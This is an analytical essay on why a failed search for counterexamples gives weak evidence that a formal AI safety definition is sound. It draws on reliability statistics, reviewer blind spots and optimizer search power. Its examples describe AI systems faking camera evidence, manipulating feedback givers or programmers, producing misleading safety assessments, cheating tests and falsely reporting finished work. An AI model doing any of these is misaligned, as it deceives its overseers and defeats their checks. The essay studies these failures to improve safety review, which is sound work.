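# Why failure to find counterexamples is weak evidence that a safety definition is sound

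## What a safety definition is and how people test one

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Some alignment researchers take a property that people want an AI system to have, such as "the system does not resist being shut down" or "the system has few side effects", write it as a mathematical statement, and try to prove that a system satisfies that statement. The informal property is called a desideratum, and the mathematical statement meant to capture it is called a safety definition.

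This approach becomes more appealing as AI systems become more powerful. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024), a programme document from a British research funding agency, gives the usual reason: advanced AI may exploit situations beyond human experience, so ordinary testing will not be reliable enough to certify it, but proof might be. A related proposal, *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems*, has three components. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model describes the system's surroundings, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to that model. Both proposals require someone to first write down what "safe" means.

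### From "change little" to a formula

Suppose someone asks a household robot to bring a book from the shelf and to change little else on the way. "Change little else" is the safety goal. To turn it into a safety definition, the designer has to decide what counts as a change, what to compare it with, and how much is too much. A simple definition could use the distance between where each object in the house is when the robot hands over the book and where it would have been if the robot had stayed switched off. C is the sum of these distances, and the robot's behaviour satisfies the definition if C is no more than 5 metres.

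Carrying the book across the room adds 4 metres to C, so it passes. Pulling the bookcase over fails, because thirty books land a metre or more from their places. In both cases the formula agrees with the request. But suppose a bottle of bleach stands in front of the book, and the robot moves it half a metre down to the floor, beside a crawling child. C is now 4.5 metres and the behaviour still passes, although the owner clearly meant "change little" to rule out new dangers like this.

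A behaviour is letter-satisfying if it meets the definition as written, as both the harmless delivery and the one with the bleach do. A counterexample is a letter-satisfying behaviour that violates the desideratum. A safety definition is sound if it has no counterexamples in the situations it is meant to cover. Soundness depends on those situations, so the 5-metre rule might be sound for a robot in a warehouse that holds only books.

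The designer can respond with a patch, a change to the definition that removes a counterexample already found. For example, the robot could measure C a year after the delivery, when any harm from the bleach would have had time to show up. But small disturbances grow, so whatever the robot does, after a year most things in a lived-in house will not be where they would otherwise have been. C is then large for every behaviour and no longer distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

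Researchers met the same sequence of difficulties with more general formulas. *low impact*, a reference article on AI agents that avoid large side effects, starts from the idea of minimising the number of things an agent affects. This fails at once, because every movement has some tiny gravitational effect on everything else, so that all actions score the same. The article then considers the total movement of all atoms compared with a world in which the agent does nothing. If the agent concludes that the world is made of quarks and contains no atoms as such, that total drops to zero. A third version assumes a general measure of distance d between outcomes that works in whatever terms the agent describes the world. The penalty for a policy π, meaning a complete plan of action, is then proportional to an average over the outcomes the agent considers possible:

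penalty(π) ∝ E[ d(outcome of π, outcome of doing nothing) ]

This is roughly a general version of the household rule, and it looks like a reasonable reading of "change little". The article describes what might happen if a very capable agent were told to cure cancer while keeping this penalty as low as possible. The agent might kill enough people to keep the annual death rate where it would have been without the cure. It might steer a hurricane, because even its slightest action rearranges the atmosphere anyway and choosing the rearrangement adds nothing to the penalty. It might alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. Each of these actions gets a low penalty, or at least one no higher than acceptable behaviour gets.

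Definitions can also err by forbidding acceptable behaviour. If the robot steadies a bookcase that is about to topple, thirty books that would have fallen to the floor stay on their shelves, C goes far over 5 metres, and the rule prohibits the rescue. At the extreme, a definition that permits only inaction is sound but useless. This error matters, but many alignment researchers consider it less serious than permitting dangerous behaviour. Worley (2018) argued in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* that attempts at alignment tend to end in either success or catastrophe, so it is better to pass over a research programme that would have worked than to pursue one that fails unexpectedly. The same asymmetry applies to definitions, and soundness concerns only whether a definition permits dangerous behaviour.

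### What a proof leaves open

Suppose a mathematician proves that the robot's control program keeps C at or below 5 metres in every house the world model describes. The proof is useful because it rules out, for example, a programming error that sends the robot through the bookcase. But it does not make the child any safer from the bleach, because moving the bottle does not exceed the limit.

To conclude that a system behaves acceptably, one needs two premises:

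1. The system's behaviour satisfies the safety definition.
2. Every behaviour that satisfies the definition, in the situations it covers, is acceptable.

The proof supplies the first. The second is the claim that the definition is sound, and it contains the word "acceptable", for which nobody has a formula. Any such formula would be another safety definition, and we would again have to ask whether it captures what people want.

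People who work on formal verification, the practice of proving properties of software, know this limit well. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguished the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and called each gap between them a substantial difficulty. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* argues that a proof guarantees that the implementation matches the specification, but an attacker can still exploit the mismatch between the specification and the world.

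Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on mathematical foundations for alignment, accepts this limit but still thinks proofs are worthwhile. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she argues that a proof reduces the whole problem to confidence in the assumptions of a model. She considers this much better than relying on a chain of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an assumption. To illustrate how the assumptions can still fail, she describes a provably secure protocol whose user picks a birthday as the password, so an intruder gets in even though the theorem is correct.

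*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) proposes a definition of strategic alignment and proves that most machine-learning algorithms in practical use do not suffer from the strategic alignment problem, though it warns that careless use of the same technology might lead to it. How reassuring this theorem is depends on whether the reader accepts the definition. If a reader suspects that some dangerous systems count as aligned under it, checking the proof again will not resolve that doubt.

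### How people look for counterexamples

Since no proof of soundness is available, people test a definition by adversarial review, a deliberate attempt, with or without tools, to find counterexamples. In alignment research much of this review has been informal. Someone posts a proposal online or writes it on a whiteboard, and others try to think of an unacceptable behaviour that it allows. An explicit formula makes this easier. Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on measures of side effects, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one possible advantage of defining such a measure is that people can inspect this part of the agent's objective, whereas a system that learns human values as a whole has no such separate part.

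Reviewers find some flaws within seconds. The article *low impact* recounts that someone wrote a penalty on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, immediately objected to the denominator. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on further reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. Other flaws take more thought to find. Stuart Armstrong noticed that if two AI systems are each prepared to do the other's work, each can correctly calculate that the outcome would be almost the same without it. Both then get impact scores close to zero, even though together they change a great deal. Armstrong also proposed several approaches to low impact, and according to the article, reviewers rejected most of them.

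In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a working method based on this kind of criticism. He applies it to training algorithms rather than finished definitions, but the test has the same form. He alternates between thinking of a plausible algorithm for aligning an AI system and thinking of a plausible story about how that algorithm fails. An algorithm fails if the resulting system strategically deceives people and resists correction, or if the algorithm cannot compete with less careful ones. One story is enough to rule the algorithm out, even if it is unlikely, as long as it is consistent with what he knows about the world. He chose this strict standard partly for speed, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice.

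Christiano's simplest example is an AI that predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan and picks plans whose predicted footage people rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, quietly acquires resources, and uses them to make the cameras show something pleasant but false. Christiano did not claim that this would certainly happen, but he could see no contradiction in the story, so he went on to the next proposal.

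In a later round, Christiano considered a scheme that searches for models of the world which a human can understand. He told a story in which the AI instead simulates the world atom by atom and reads the camera data straight off the simulation. The story turned out to be impossible, because the computer would have to simulate a world that contains the computer itself. He then found that a more complicated version, in which the AI reasons partly in rough, high-level terms, brought back the problem with the scheme. Proposed counterexamples therefore need checking too, but the standard for a valid one is loose, and Christiano admits that "plausible story" is a vague term. Nobody can write out the entire world to support such a story, the way a computer scientist can write out the entire network on which they claim an algorithm is slow.

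He gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can come up with a plausible failure story, and said his optimism came largely from intuition. At best, he expected convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing" to find such a story, not a proof of safety. Even then, he wrote, experiments could turn up failures nobody had anticipated.

A later report on the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows presented much the same procedure as a dialogue between a Builder, who makes proposals, and a Breaker, who tries to break them. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, analysed the two roles in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He treats the game as cooperative. Both players want to know which plans work, but the Breaker is mainly responsible for trying to keep bad plans from being accepted, and the Builder for trying to keep good ones from being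 rejected. The Builder has to argue that a plan is safe using as few assumptions as possible, all of them explicit and plausible. The Breaker can give an example showing that an assumption is less plausible than it looked, or describe a case that fits all the assumptions and still ends badly. For a safety definition, the second kind of attack is a counterexample in the strict sense.

Demski adds that a single counterexample the Breaker finds may be too improbable to worry about and yet make it obvious that many more of the same type exist, which together may be too probable to dismiss. His main example of such a type comes from systems that learn from human feedback. Any feedback people give fits the lesson they had in mind, but it also fits the goal of getting good feedback by any means, including manipulating the people who give it.

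He also thinks the type of objection is informative. If the Breaker can raise only fiddly technical points, that is normally a good sign, because a Breaker who saw a fundamental flaw should have presented it. In a footnote, he allows that the Breaker may instead have a vague sense that the whole plan is doomed but be able to put only the technical objections into words. An observer could not tell these two situations apart by counting objections.

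One reader objected that the game pushes researchers to treat every speculative danger as real, so that they end up considering only a few convoluted solutions and drop simple approaches that experiments might have shown to work. Demski replied that the Builder can answer a counterexample with that kind of argument or evidence, but conceded that people may in practice give counterexamples too much weight. If the reader is right, the game mostly causes researchers to dismiss good proposals too early, which gives no additional reason to doubt the proposals that survive.

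### Kosoy's agenda and the appeal to cryptography

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is one of the more ambitious attempts to replace stories about safety with definitions and proofs. It builds on the mathematical theory of learning and aims at a general theory of agents, meaning systems that have goals, learn detailed models of the world and use them to make long-term plans. Kosoy told Will Petillo in an interview that the theory should first yield a rigorous definition of an aligned agent, and that researchers could then look for algorithms they can prove safe under that definition. Where a proof is out of reach, she would accept a conjecture like those in cryptography, some of which have "very strong evidential support". *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes the same fallback.

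The comparison is to a field where people trust their money and secrets to unproved statements, largely because many capable people have tried to refute them and failed. Kosoy expects the definitions themselves to mature similarly. Researchers start with a crude model, attack its assumptions, replace it with a better one, and repeat until the model has no obvious shortcomings and their best efforts no longer improve it. *Low impact* likewise expresses hope for a formal notion of low impact that survives "a few years of skeptical scrutiny" with no holes in it.

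None of these writers gives a number for how strongly a record of failed attempts to break a definition supports it. Christiano gives a 25–50% chance of arriving at a proposal that nobody can break, but doesn't estimate how likely that proposal would be to work. Kosoy calls the support for the cryptographic conjectures very strong, but that leaves open how strong the support for a safety definition would be if as many people had tried and failed to break it for as many years.

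## How much a failed search should raise confidence

Given estimates of two probabilities, we can calculate how much a failed search should raise confidence that a definition is sound. The first, s, is the probability that the definition is sound, judged before the review begins. The second, the detection probability d, is the chance that the review finds a counterexample if one exists.

Imagine 1,000 safety definitions, of which 100 are sound, so that s is 0.1. Reviewers with d = 0.5 examine all of them. They find counterexamples to 450 of the 900 unsound definitions and miss the other 450. The 550 survivors are these 450 and the 100 sound definitions, so the chance that a given survivor is sound is 100/550, or 0.18. The general formula, a case of Bayes' rule, is

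P(sound | reviewers find nothing) = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

With the same s, the formula gives 0.53 for d = 0.9 and 0.92 for d = 0.99. A failed search is therefore evidence of soundness, and a very thorough one can justify thinking a definition is probably sound even if it seemed probably unsound before. The formula assumes that reviewers never reject a sound definition because of an invalid counterexample.

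Surviving a review multiplies the odds that the definition is sound by 1/(1 − d). In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9. A review with d = 0.5 doubles them, one with d = 0.9 multiplies them by 10, and one with d = 0.99 multiplies them by 100, so most of the gain comes from the last few percentage points of d. Raising the probability of soundness from 0.1 to 0.9 requires an 81-fold increase in the odds, which takes a d of about 0.988.

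Some reviews do reach such values. For example, suppose the 5-metre rule applies in a warehouse that holds 200 books, and the robot can bring each book to the desk by five routes. Reviewers can check all 1,000 deliveries, so they will miss a counterexample only if they misjudge a delivery. They can't do this for a lived-in house, because nobody can list all the possible deliveries there.

For most safety definitions nobody knows d, the chance that a review finds a counterexample if one exists, although experiments with planted errors give rough values for similar tasks. Uncertainty about d reduces the confidence gained from a failed search more than one might expect. Suppose an observer thinks a review is equally likely to have d = 0.99 or d = 0.1. The average chance of missing a counterexample is then 0.455, so a failed search raises s, the probability that the definition is sound, from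 0.1 to only 0.20. A failed search is also evidence that the review was weak, because the definition was 90% likely to have a counterexample and a strong review would probably have found it. When the reviewers report nothing, the chance that the review had d = 0.99 falls from 50% to 11%.

### Adding reviewers

Adding reviewers raises d if they work independently. If each reviewer has a d of 0.2, the probability that ten of them all miss an existing counterexample is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the group has a d of about 0.89. If the group finds nothing, the probability of soundness rises from 0.1 to about 0.51. With twenty such reviewers, it would rise to about 0.91.

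This calculation fails if the reviewers tend to miss the same things. They may all look for physical damage, for example, and never consider a robot that changes what its owner wants. Suppose that 30% of unsound definitions have counterexamples only in a shared blind spot of this sort, and that each reviewer has a 0.2 chance of finding a counterexample in any other unsound definition. The ten reviewers now miss with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.11, or about 0.38, and their failure to find anything raises 0.1 to only about 0.23. If b is the share of unsound definitions that fall in the blind spot and n is the number of reviewers, the formula becomes

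P(sound | n reviewers find nothing) = s / (s + (1 − s)(b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ))

As n grows, the last term shrinks to zero but b does not change. With b = 0.3, the probability cannot exceed 0.27, however many reviewers there are.

| Reviewers who find nothing | No shared blind spot | b = 5% | b = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
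| 50 | 0.999 or more | 0.69 | 0.27 |

Surviving any number of these reviews multiplies the odds that a definition is sound by at most 1/b. To raise the probability of soundness from 0.1 to 0.9, the blind spot must cover no more than about 1.2% of unsound definitions. One reviewer with a different outlook can raise confidence more than many similar ones. Suppose an eleventh reviewer looks only where the first ten never look and finds half of the counterexamples there. If this reviewer also finds nothing, the probability rises from 0.23 to 0.33, which is higher than a thousand more reviewers like the first ten could raise it.

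Software engineers have studied the same problem. They hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote on each output. Such a system fails only when several versions fail on the same input, which would be extremely rare if they failed independently. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA analysis by Butler and Finelli, describes the best-known test of this idea. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict.

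Separately developed versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because programmers make similar mistakes. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a second reason, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, and another version is more likely to fail on it too.

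Counterexamples also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all unsound definitions have easy counterexamples, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.38, and half have hard ones, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.02. The average is still 0.2, every counterexample can be found, and the reviewers work independently. Yet all ten reviewers miss with probability 0.41, almost entirely because of the hard cases. Their failure raises the probability that the definition is sound from 0.1 to 0.21, compared with 0.51 if every counterexample were equally difficult.

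Checking whether reviewers fail independently is also difficult. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is hundreds of times more often than if they failed independently. Yet a century of testing would most likely produce no joint failures, and an engineer might conclude that the versions were independent. A research community that has reviewed a few dozen definitions has far less evidence about whether its reviewers fail independently.

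### What random tests can establish

Reviewers can also draw cases at random. Suppose a simulator generates n deliveries that satisfy the 5-metre rule, chosen in the same proportions as in the robot's real work, and people judge each one. If a fraction p of such deliveries are counterexamples, the chance that all n are acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If all 300 deliveries in a sample are acceptable, the bound is 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, 300 acceptable deliveries in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

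A safety definition can have a low failure rate and still be unsound. One that permits a disaster in one delivery out of a million will nearly always pass 300 random tests, and will usually pass 30,000.

The bound also holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the trials. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If none of the 300 simulated houses has a crawling child in it, the 1% bound applies only to houses without crawling children. People who try to think of counterexamples go straight to suspicious cases instead of sampling at random. They may find a one-in-a-million disaster in an afternoon this way, but the number of cases they have considered cannot serve as n in the rule of three.

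The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a student of sea life who casts a net with a two-inch mesh, examines the catch, and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses the net as an example of how a method of observation can filter what is observed. Suppose either all the fish in a lake are longer than ten inches or only half are, and someone nets fifty fish, all longer than ten inches. If the net can hold fish of any size, this catch is overwhelming evidence for the first hypothesis. If every shorter fish slips through the mesh, the catch would look the same under both hypotheses, so it supports neither. Similarly, if reviewers consider only physical side effects, their failure to find a counterexample is no evidence about an agent that alters its programmers' minds. Their d for that kind of counterexample is zero, however many hours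 they spend.

Even perfectly representative tests cannot establish the low failure rates that some dangerous applications need. Aviation rules require certain equipment in civil aircraft to cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without one. To have even that chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

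A strong prior opinion that a program is reliable reduces the testing needed to become confident in it, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer tests a program for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. This requires the observer to have believed before the test that the chance was about 46%. They concluded that no existing method could validate such extreme reliability in complex software.

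Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for software that lives depend on. They calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and ten thousand copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce one. These results concern claims of extreme reliability. According to both papers, testing can support more modest claims. A user who can tolerate one failure in a hundred deliveries may be satisfied with 300 successful tests.

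Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible. As tests grow longer, however, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test oracle, the procedure that decides if an output is correct, can be trusted. For a safety definition, the oracle is somebody's judgement that a behaviour is acceptable, so even if a simulator produces a million cases overnight, people still have to notice the harmful ones.

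### Starting beliefs and worst cases

The results above depend heavily on s, which is hard to justify. One could estimate s from the drafters' record. If all n earlier products of a method succeeded, and one began with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 6/7 for five successes. They consider even this optimistic, since the next product may differ from the earlier ones. Safety definitions are harder still to assess this way, because nobody knows for certain which of the earlier ones were sound.

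A family of methods called conservative Bayesian inference is designed to need fewer assumptions. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend. The method then considers every prior distribution (a complete assignment of initial probabilities) that fits those beliefs, and gives the least favourable conclusion that any of them yields.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, apply this to the claim that a program will never fail in its intended environment, which resembles the claim that a definition is sound. In one case, the assessor gives a probability of 0.5 to perfection and 0.05 to a failure rate worse than one in a thousand uses. The remaining 0.45 covers failure rates between zero and one in a thousand, but the assessor doesn't specify how it is distributed. After the program passes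 100,000 tests, the lowest probability of perfection consistent with these judgments rises from 0.5 to 0.53, and no number of further passed tests would raise it above that.

The reason is the same as for the blind-spot ceiling. In the worst case, the whole 0.45 is the probability of failures so rare that no feasible test would reveal them. Testing can then eliminate only the 0.05, so confidence can rise only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53.

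Zhao and colleagues find this result too pessimistic to be useful, and argue that a reasonable assessor would reject such extreme priors. They then allow only smooth, single-peaked distributions from one standard family over the non-zero failure rates. The same 100,000 tests now raise confidence from 0.5 to 0.98. If the assessor is certain that any imperfect program would fail at least once in a thousand uses on average, 10,000 clean tests are enough to raise it above 0.9999. These results differ so much only because they assume different beliefs about rare failures. Zhao and colleagues do not think anyone could reasonably be certain that all imperfect software fails that often. A similar certainty might be justified for a safety definition in a narrow domain, if someone could prove that any counterexample would recur in a sizeable share of cases. A failed search would then be very strong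 evidence.

A seemingly pessimistic assumption about faulty programs can make an assessor overconfident that a program has no faults. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) discusses an assessor who assumes that if a program has faults, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This implies that a faulty program fails half the time on average and would fail almost at once, so the assessor treats a short run without failures as strong evidence that there are no faults. Starting from an even chance of no faults, nine clean tests raise that probability to 0.91. A critic who expects unsound definitions to have glaring counterexamples will likewise put too much trust in the first definition without one.

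Strigini and Povyakalo also show what a clean record does support under worst-case assumptions. They imagine a safety system in a fleet of cars, with an even chance of being free of faults, that has run for a year without failing. Let u be the chance that a faulty system gets through one year. The probability that the second year will be clean, given that the first one was, is

(0.5 + 0.5u²) / (0.5 + 0.5u)

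If u is close to 1, a faulty system will probably survive the second year too. If u is close to 0, the first year would have exposed it. The probability of a second clean year is lowest when u is about 0.41, and even then it is 0.83. Over longer periods, this minimum falls toward the original 0.5. So a definition that has survived ten years of review will probably survive another year of review by similar people using similar methods, but concluding that it is sound takes much more evidence.

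These calculations, like the rule of three, assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) derived conservative bounds that can also account for an assessor's doubts about that assumption, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*.

### Patching until reviewers find nothing

All these calculations concern a fixed object that passes its tests. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that when a program fails, engineers usually find and fix the fault, which creates a new product that needs a new prior. Safety definitions tend to develop in the same way, as in Kosoy's cycle of attacking a crude model and replacing it until no shortcomings are obvious. Drafters who keep revising until reviewers find no flaws will eventually have a definition that passes review, whether or not it is sound.

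Suppose 1,000 teams each write a first draft. Of these drafts, 750 have a visible flaw, which reviewers always find, and 600 have a hidden flaw, which they never find. The flaws occur independently, so 100 drafts have neither and s is again 0.1. If each team may submit only once, 250 drafts survive review, and 100 of those are sound. A surviving draft therefore has a 40% chance of being sound.

Suppose the teams now patch every visible flaw and resubmit, and that patches always work and never introduce new flaws. All 1,000 definitions eventually survive review, and 400 of them are sound, up from 100 before patching. The final clean review adds no evidence of soundness, because the 600 unsound definitions that reach it have only hidden flaws. Its d is therefore zero, and the probability that a surviving definition is sound stays at 0.4. An observer who had watched these reviewers catch one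 flaw after another might assume a d of 0.99 and calculate a probability of 0.92 instead.

Real patches are less reliable. Measuring the household robot's effects a year later fixed the bleach problem but made the rule useless. If each patch has a 10% chance of introducing a hidden flaw, the probability that a definition is sound after five patches is 0.4 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.24, compared with 0.4 for one that passed on its first submission. The last review of each looks the same, so judging how far to trust a definition requires knowing how many versions came before it.

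Experience with software fits this picture, since faults that cause frequent failures appear early and engineers remove them first. Butler and Finelli describe a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. Extending the trend, they estimate that reaching an aircraft-grade failure rate would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also report evidence that in some large systems, after a long history of fixes, the next fix is as likely to make the software worse as to make it better.

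If a counterexample leads the drafters to understand a whole type of failure, as Demski hopes, their patch may also remove flaws that nobody had found. The value of d can also rise above zero if new reviewers search in a different way, because they may find flaws that the first group never could. Their failure to find any would then be evidence again. That advantage shrinks each time the drafters patch what these reviewers find and send the result back to them.

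### Drafters selected for passing review

The hidden flaws discussed so far are accidental. A drafter whose success depends on approval may produce more of them without intending to deceive. For example, a researcher learns which objections colleagues usually raise and writes definitions that avoid them. The pressure can be much stronger for an AI system, because training can directly reward outputs that people approve.

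Suppose an untrained system writes 100 definitions, 10 of them sound, and reviewers with a detection probability of d = 0.9 reject 81 of the 90 unsound ones. The survivors are 10 sound and 9 unsound definitions. If training makes the system write only definitions like the survivors, in the same proportions, 53% of its output will be sound, up from 10%. But the unsound definitions it still writes are the sort these reviewers miss. If the reviewers still assume d = 0.9, they will conclude that a definition they pass is 92% likely to be sound, when the true figure is still about 53%. The detection probability depends on the drafter as well as the reviewers, and it can fall sharply when the drafter changes.

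*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the general version of this argument. It considers plans to hand alignment research over to AI agents step by step. Each generation of agents would help produce an overall safety assessment of the next, expressed as the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The paper argues that even if the research agents do not sabotage the work, they could produce an assessment that is convincing and badly wrong.

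Their argument depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Unlike checking a mathematical proof, deciding whether an experiment on a weaker model is evidence about a stronger one is such a task. Judging whether a safety definition captures its desideratum seems to be another, since no formula defines "acceptable".

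People reward work on such tasks when it looks right to them, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they do not notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers do not look for because no human would make them. In one example from the paper, an agent's file name reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to check, and may come to rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

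Correlated errors weaken the evidence further. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Together the papers would be reassuring if their evidence were independent, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents work, they can all be wrong at once, and the true risk is much higher than it appears. An eleventh paper that relies on the same theory adds little. AI agents that share training data and internal parameters may have more such mistakes in common than human researchers do. Picking out a few key papers would leave fewer correlations to track, but would require trusting whoever picks them.

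Science usually corrects its mistakes because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can count on this, since the experiment that exposes an over-optimistic assessment might be the release of a dangerous system.

The paper reports no experiment of its own, so it does not show how large the effect is. It does cite evidence that current models misrepresent their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch and that human research also contains undetected errors, but they claim that AI agents' errors will probably be harder to find.

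The argument has less force where something other than human approval determines success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that automated researchers made progress on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. It also warns, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A drafter can also learn to exploit a benchmark, but people can at least run a new test the drafter has never seen.

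For fuzzy tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team, with its own AI assistance, tries to find them. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can count how many the second team misses. That would give a value of d for errors hidden on purpose. Such errors are closer than ordinary mistakes to the case of a drafter selected for passing review.

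## The gap between what reviewers search and what an optimizer searches

A counterexample that nobody has found causes harm only if the system behaves that way. Suppose the household robot picks its deliveries at random from those the 5-metre rule permits, and one in a billion of these is a counterexample. The owner could probably use the robot for a lifetime without coming to harm. But designers want a robot that does its task well, so they usually build an optimizer, a process that searches many permitted behaviours for the one that scores best. The behaviour it chooses may be extremely rare among all those the definition permits. A review that is good enough for a robot acting at random may therefore be far too weak for an optimizer.

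### Search power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on this kind of search. One ranks all possible outcomes by how well they meet the goal, counts those at least as good as the outcome achieved, and divides by the total. The result is the size of the target that the process hit, as a fraction of everything it could have hit. Because these fractions are often tiny, he takes a logarithm:

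search power in bits = log₂(1 / fraction of outcomes at least as good)

Hitting a one-in-a-thousand target takes about 10 bits of optimization, one in a million about 20, and one in a billion about 30. Each additional bit halves the size of the target. The best of N randomly drawn candidates typically falls in the top 1/N of all possible candidates, so choosing the best of N provides about log₂ N bits.

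The number of bits depends on what counts as a possible outcome and how likely each outcome is without any search. An ordinary delivery represents a great many bits if we count every sequence of movements the robot's motors allow, since nearly all of them leave it twitching on the spot, but almost no bits if we count only competent deliveries. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, therefore includes a default distribution in its general setup to describe what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. To compare reviewers with an optimizer, we have to measure both against the same distribution.

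Some readers objected that Yudkowsky's measure ignores how many trials a search needs. They are right, and this matters because an optimizer can reach 40 bits without ranking a trillion candidates one by one. If a plan consists of forty separate choices between two options, and the optimizer can tell which option is better each time, it can find the best of about a trillion plans with forty comparisons. Real plans rarely divide so neatly, but search methods that improve a plan step by step exploit the same effect.

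### A one-in-a-billion counterexample

Suppose that, of the behaviours that satisfy the letter of a safety definition, one in a billion is a counterexample. Reviewers who draw 10,000 of these behaviours at random have about 13 bits of search power and about a one in 100,000 chance of finding a counterexample. An optimizer that ranks a trillion candidates from the same distribution has about 40 bits, and its candidates include about 1,000 counterexamples.

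An optimizer whose candidates include a counterexample won't necessarily choose it. If the score is unrelated to whether a behaviour is acceptable, the top-ranked candidate has a one-in-a-billion chance of being a counterexample, however many candidates there are. The danger comes from counterexamples that score well. Suppose one counterexample in ten scores higher than every acceptable behaviour. The optimizer then chooses a counterexample almost exactly when its candidates include at least one of these, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ᴺ for N candidates.

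| Candidates ranked | Search power | Chance of choosing a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 13 bits | 0.000001 |
| 100 million | 27 bits | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 30 bits | 0.10 |
| 10 billion | 33 bits | 0.63 |
| 100 billion | 37 bits | more than 0.9999 |
| 1 trillion | 40 bits | more than 0.9999 |

Between 27 and 37 bits, the system goes from almost always acceptable to almost never acceptable, though the definition and the share of counterexamples stay the same. Someone who tested the system at 27 bits would probably see nothing wrong in twenty trials.

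The comparison rests on two assumptions: that reviewers sample at random, and that some counterexamples score better than acceptable behaviour.

### Reviewers reason about kinds of case

Reviewers who try to break a definition rarely sample cases at random. One may ask whether the robot could put something dangerous within a child's reach. Perhaps half of the deliveries in which the robot moves a bottle of bleach near a crawling child are counterexamples, so the reviewer needs to imagine only one or two of them. Asking the question raises the share of counterexamples among the cases considered from one in a billion to one in two, a gain of about 29 bits, which is more than twice what 10,000 random cases provide.

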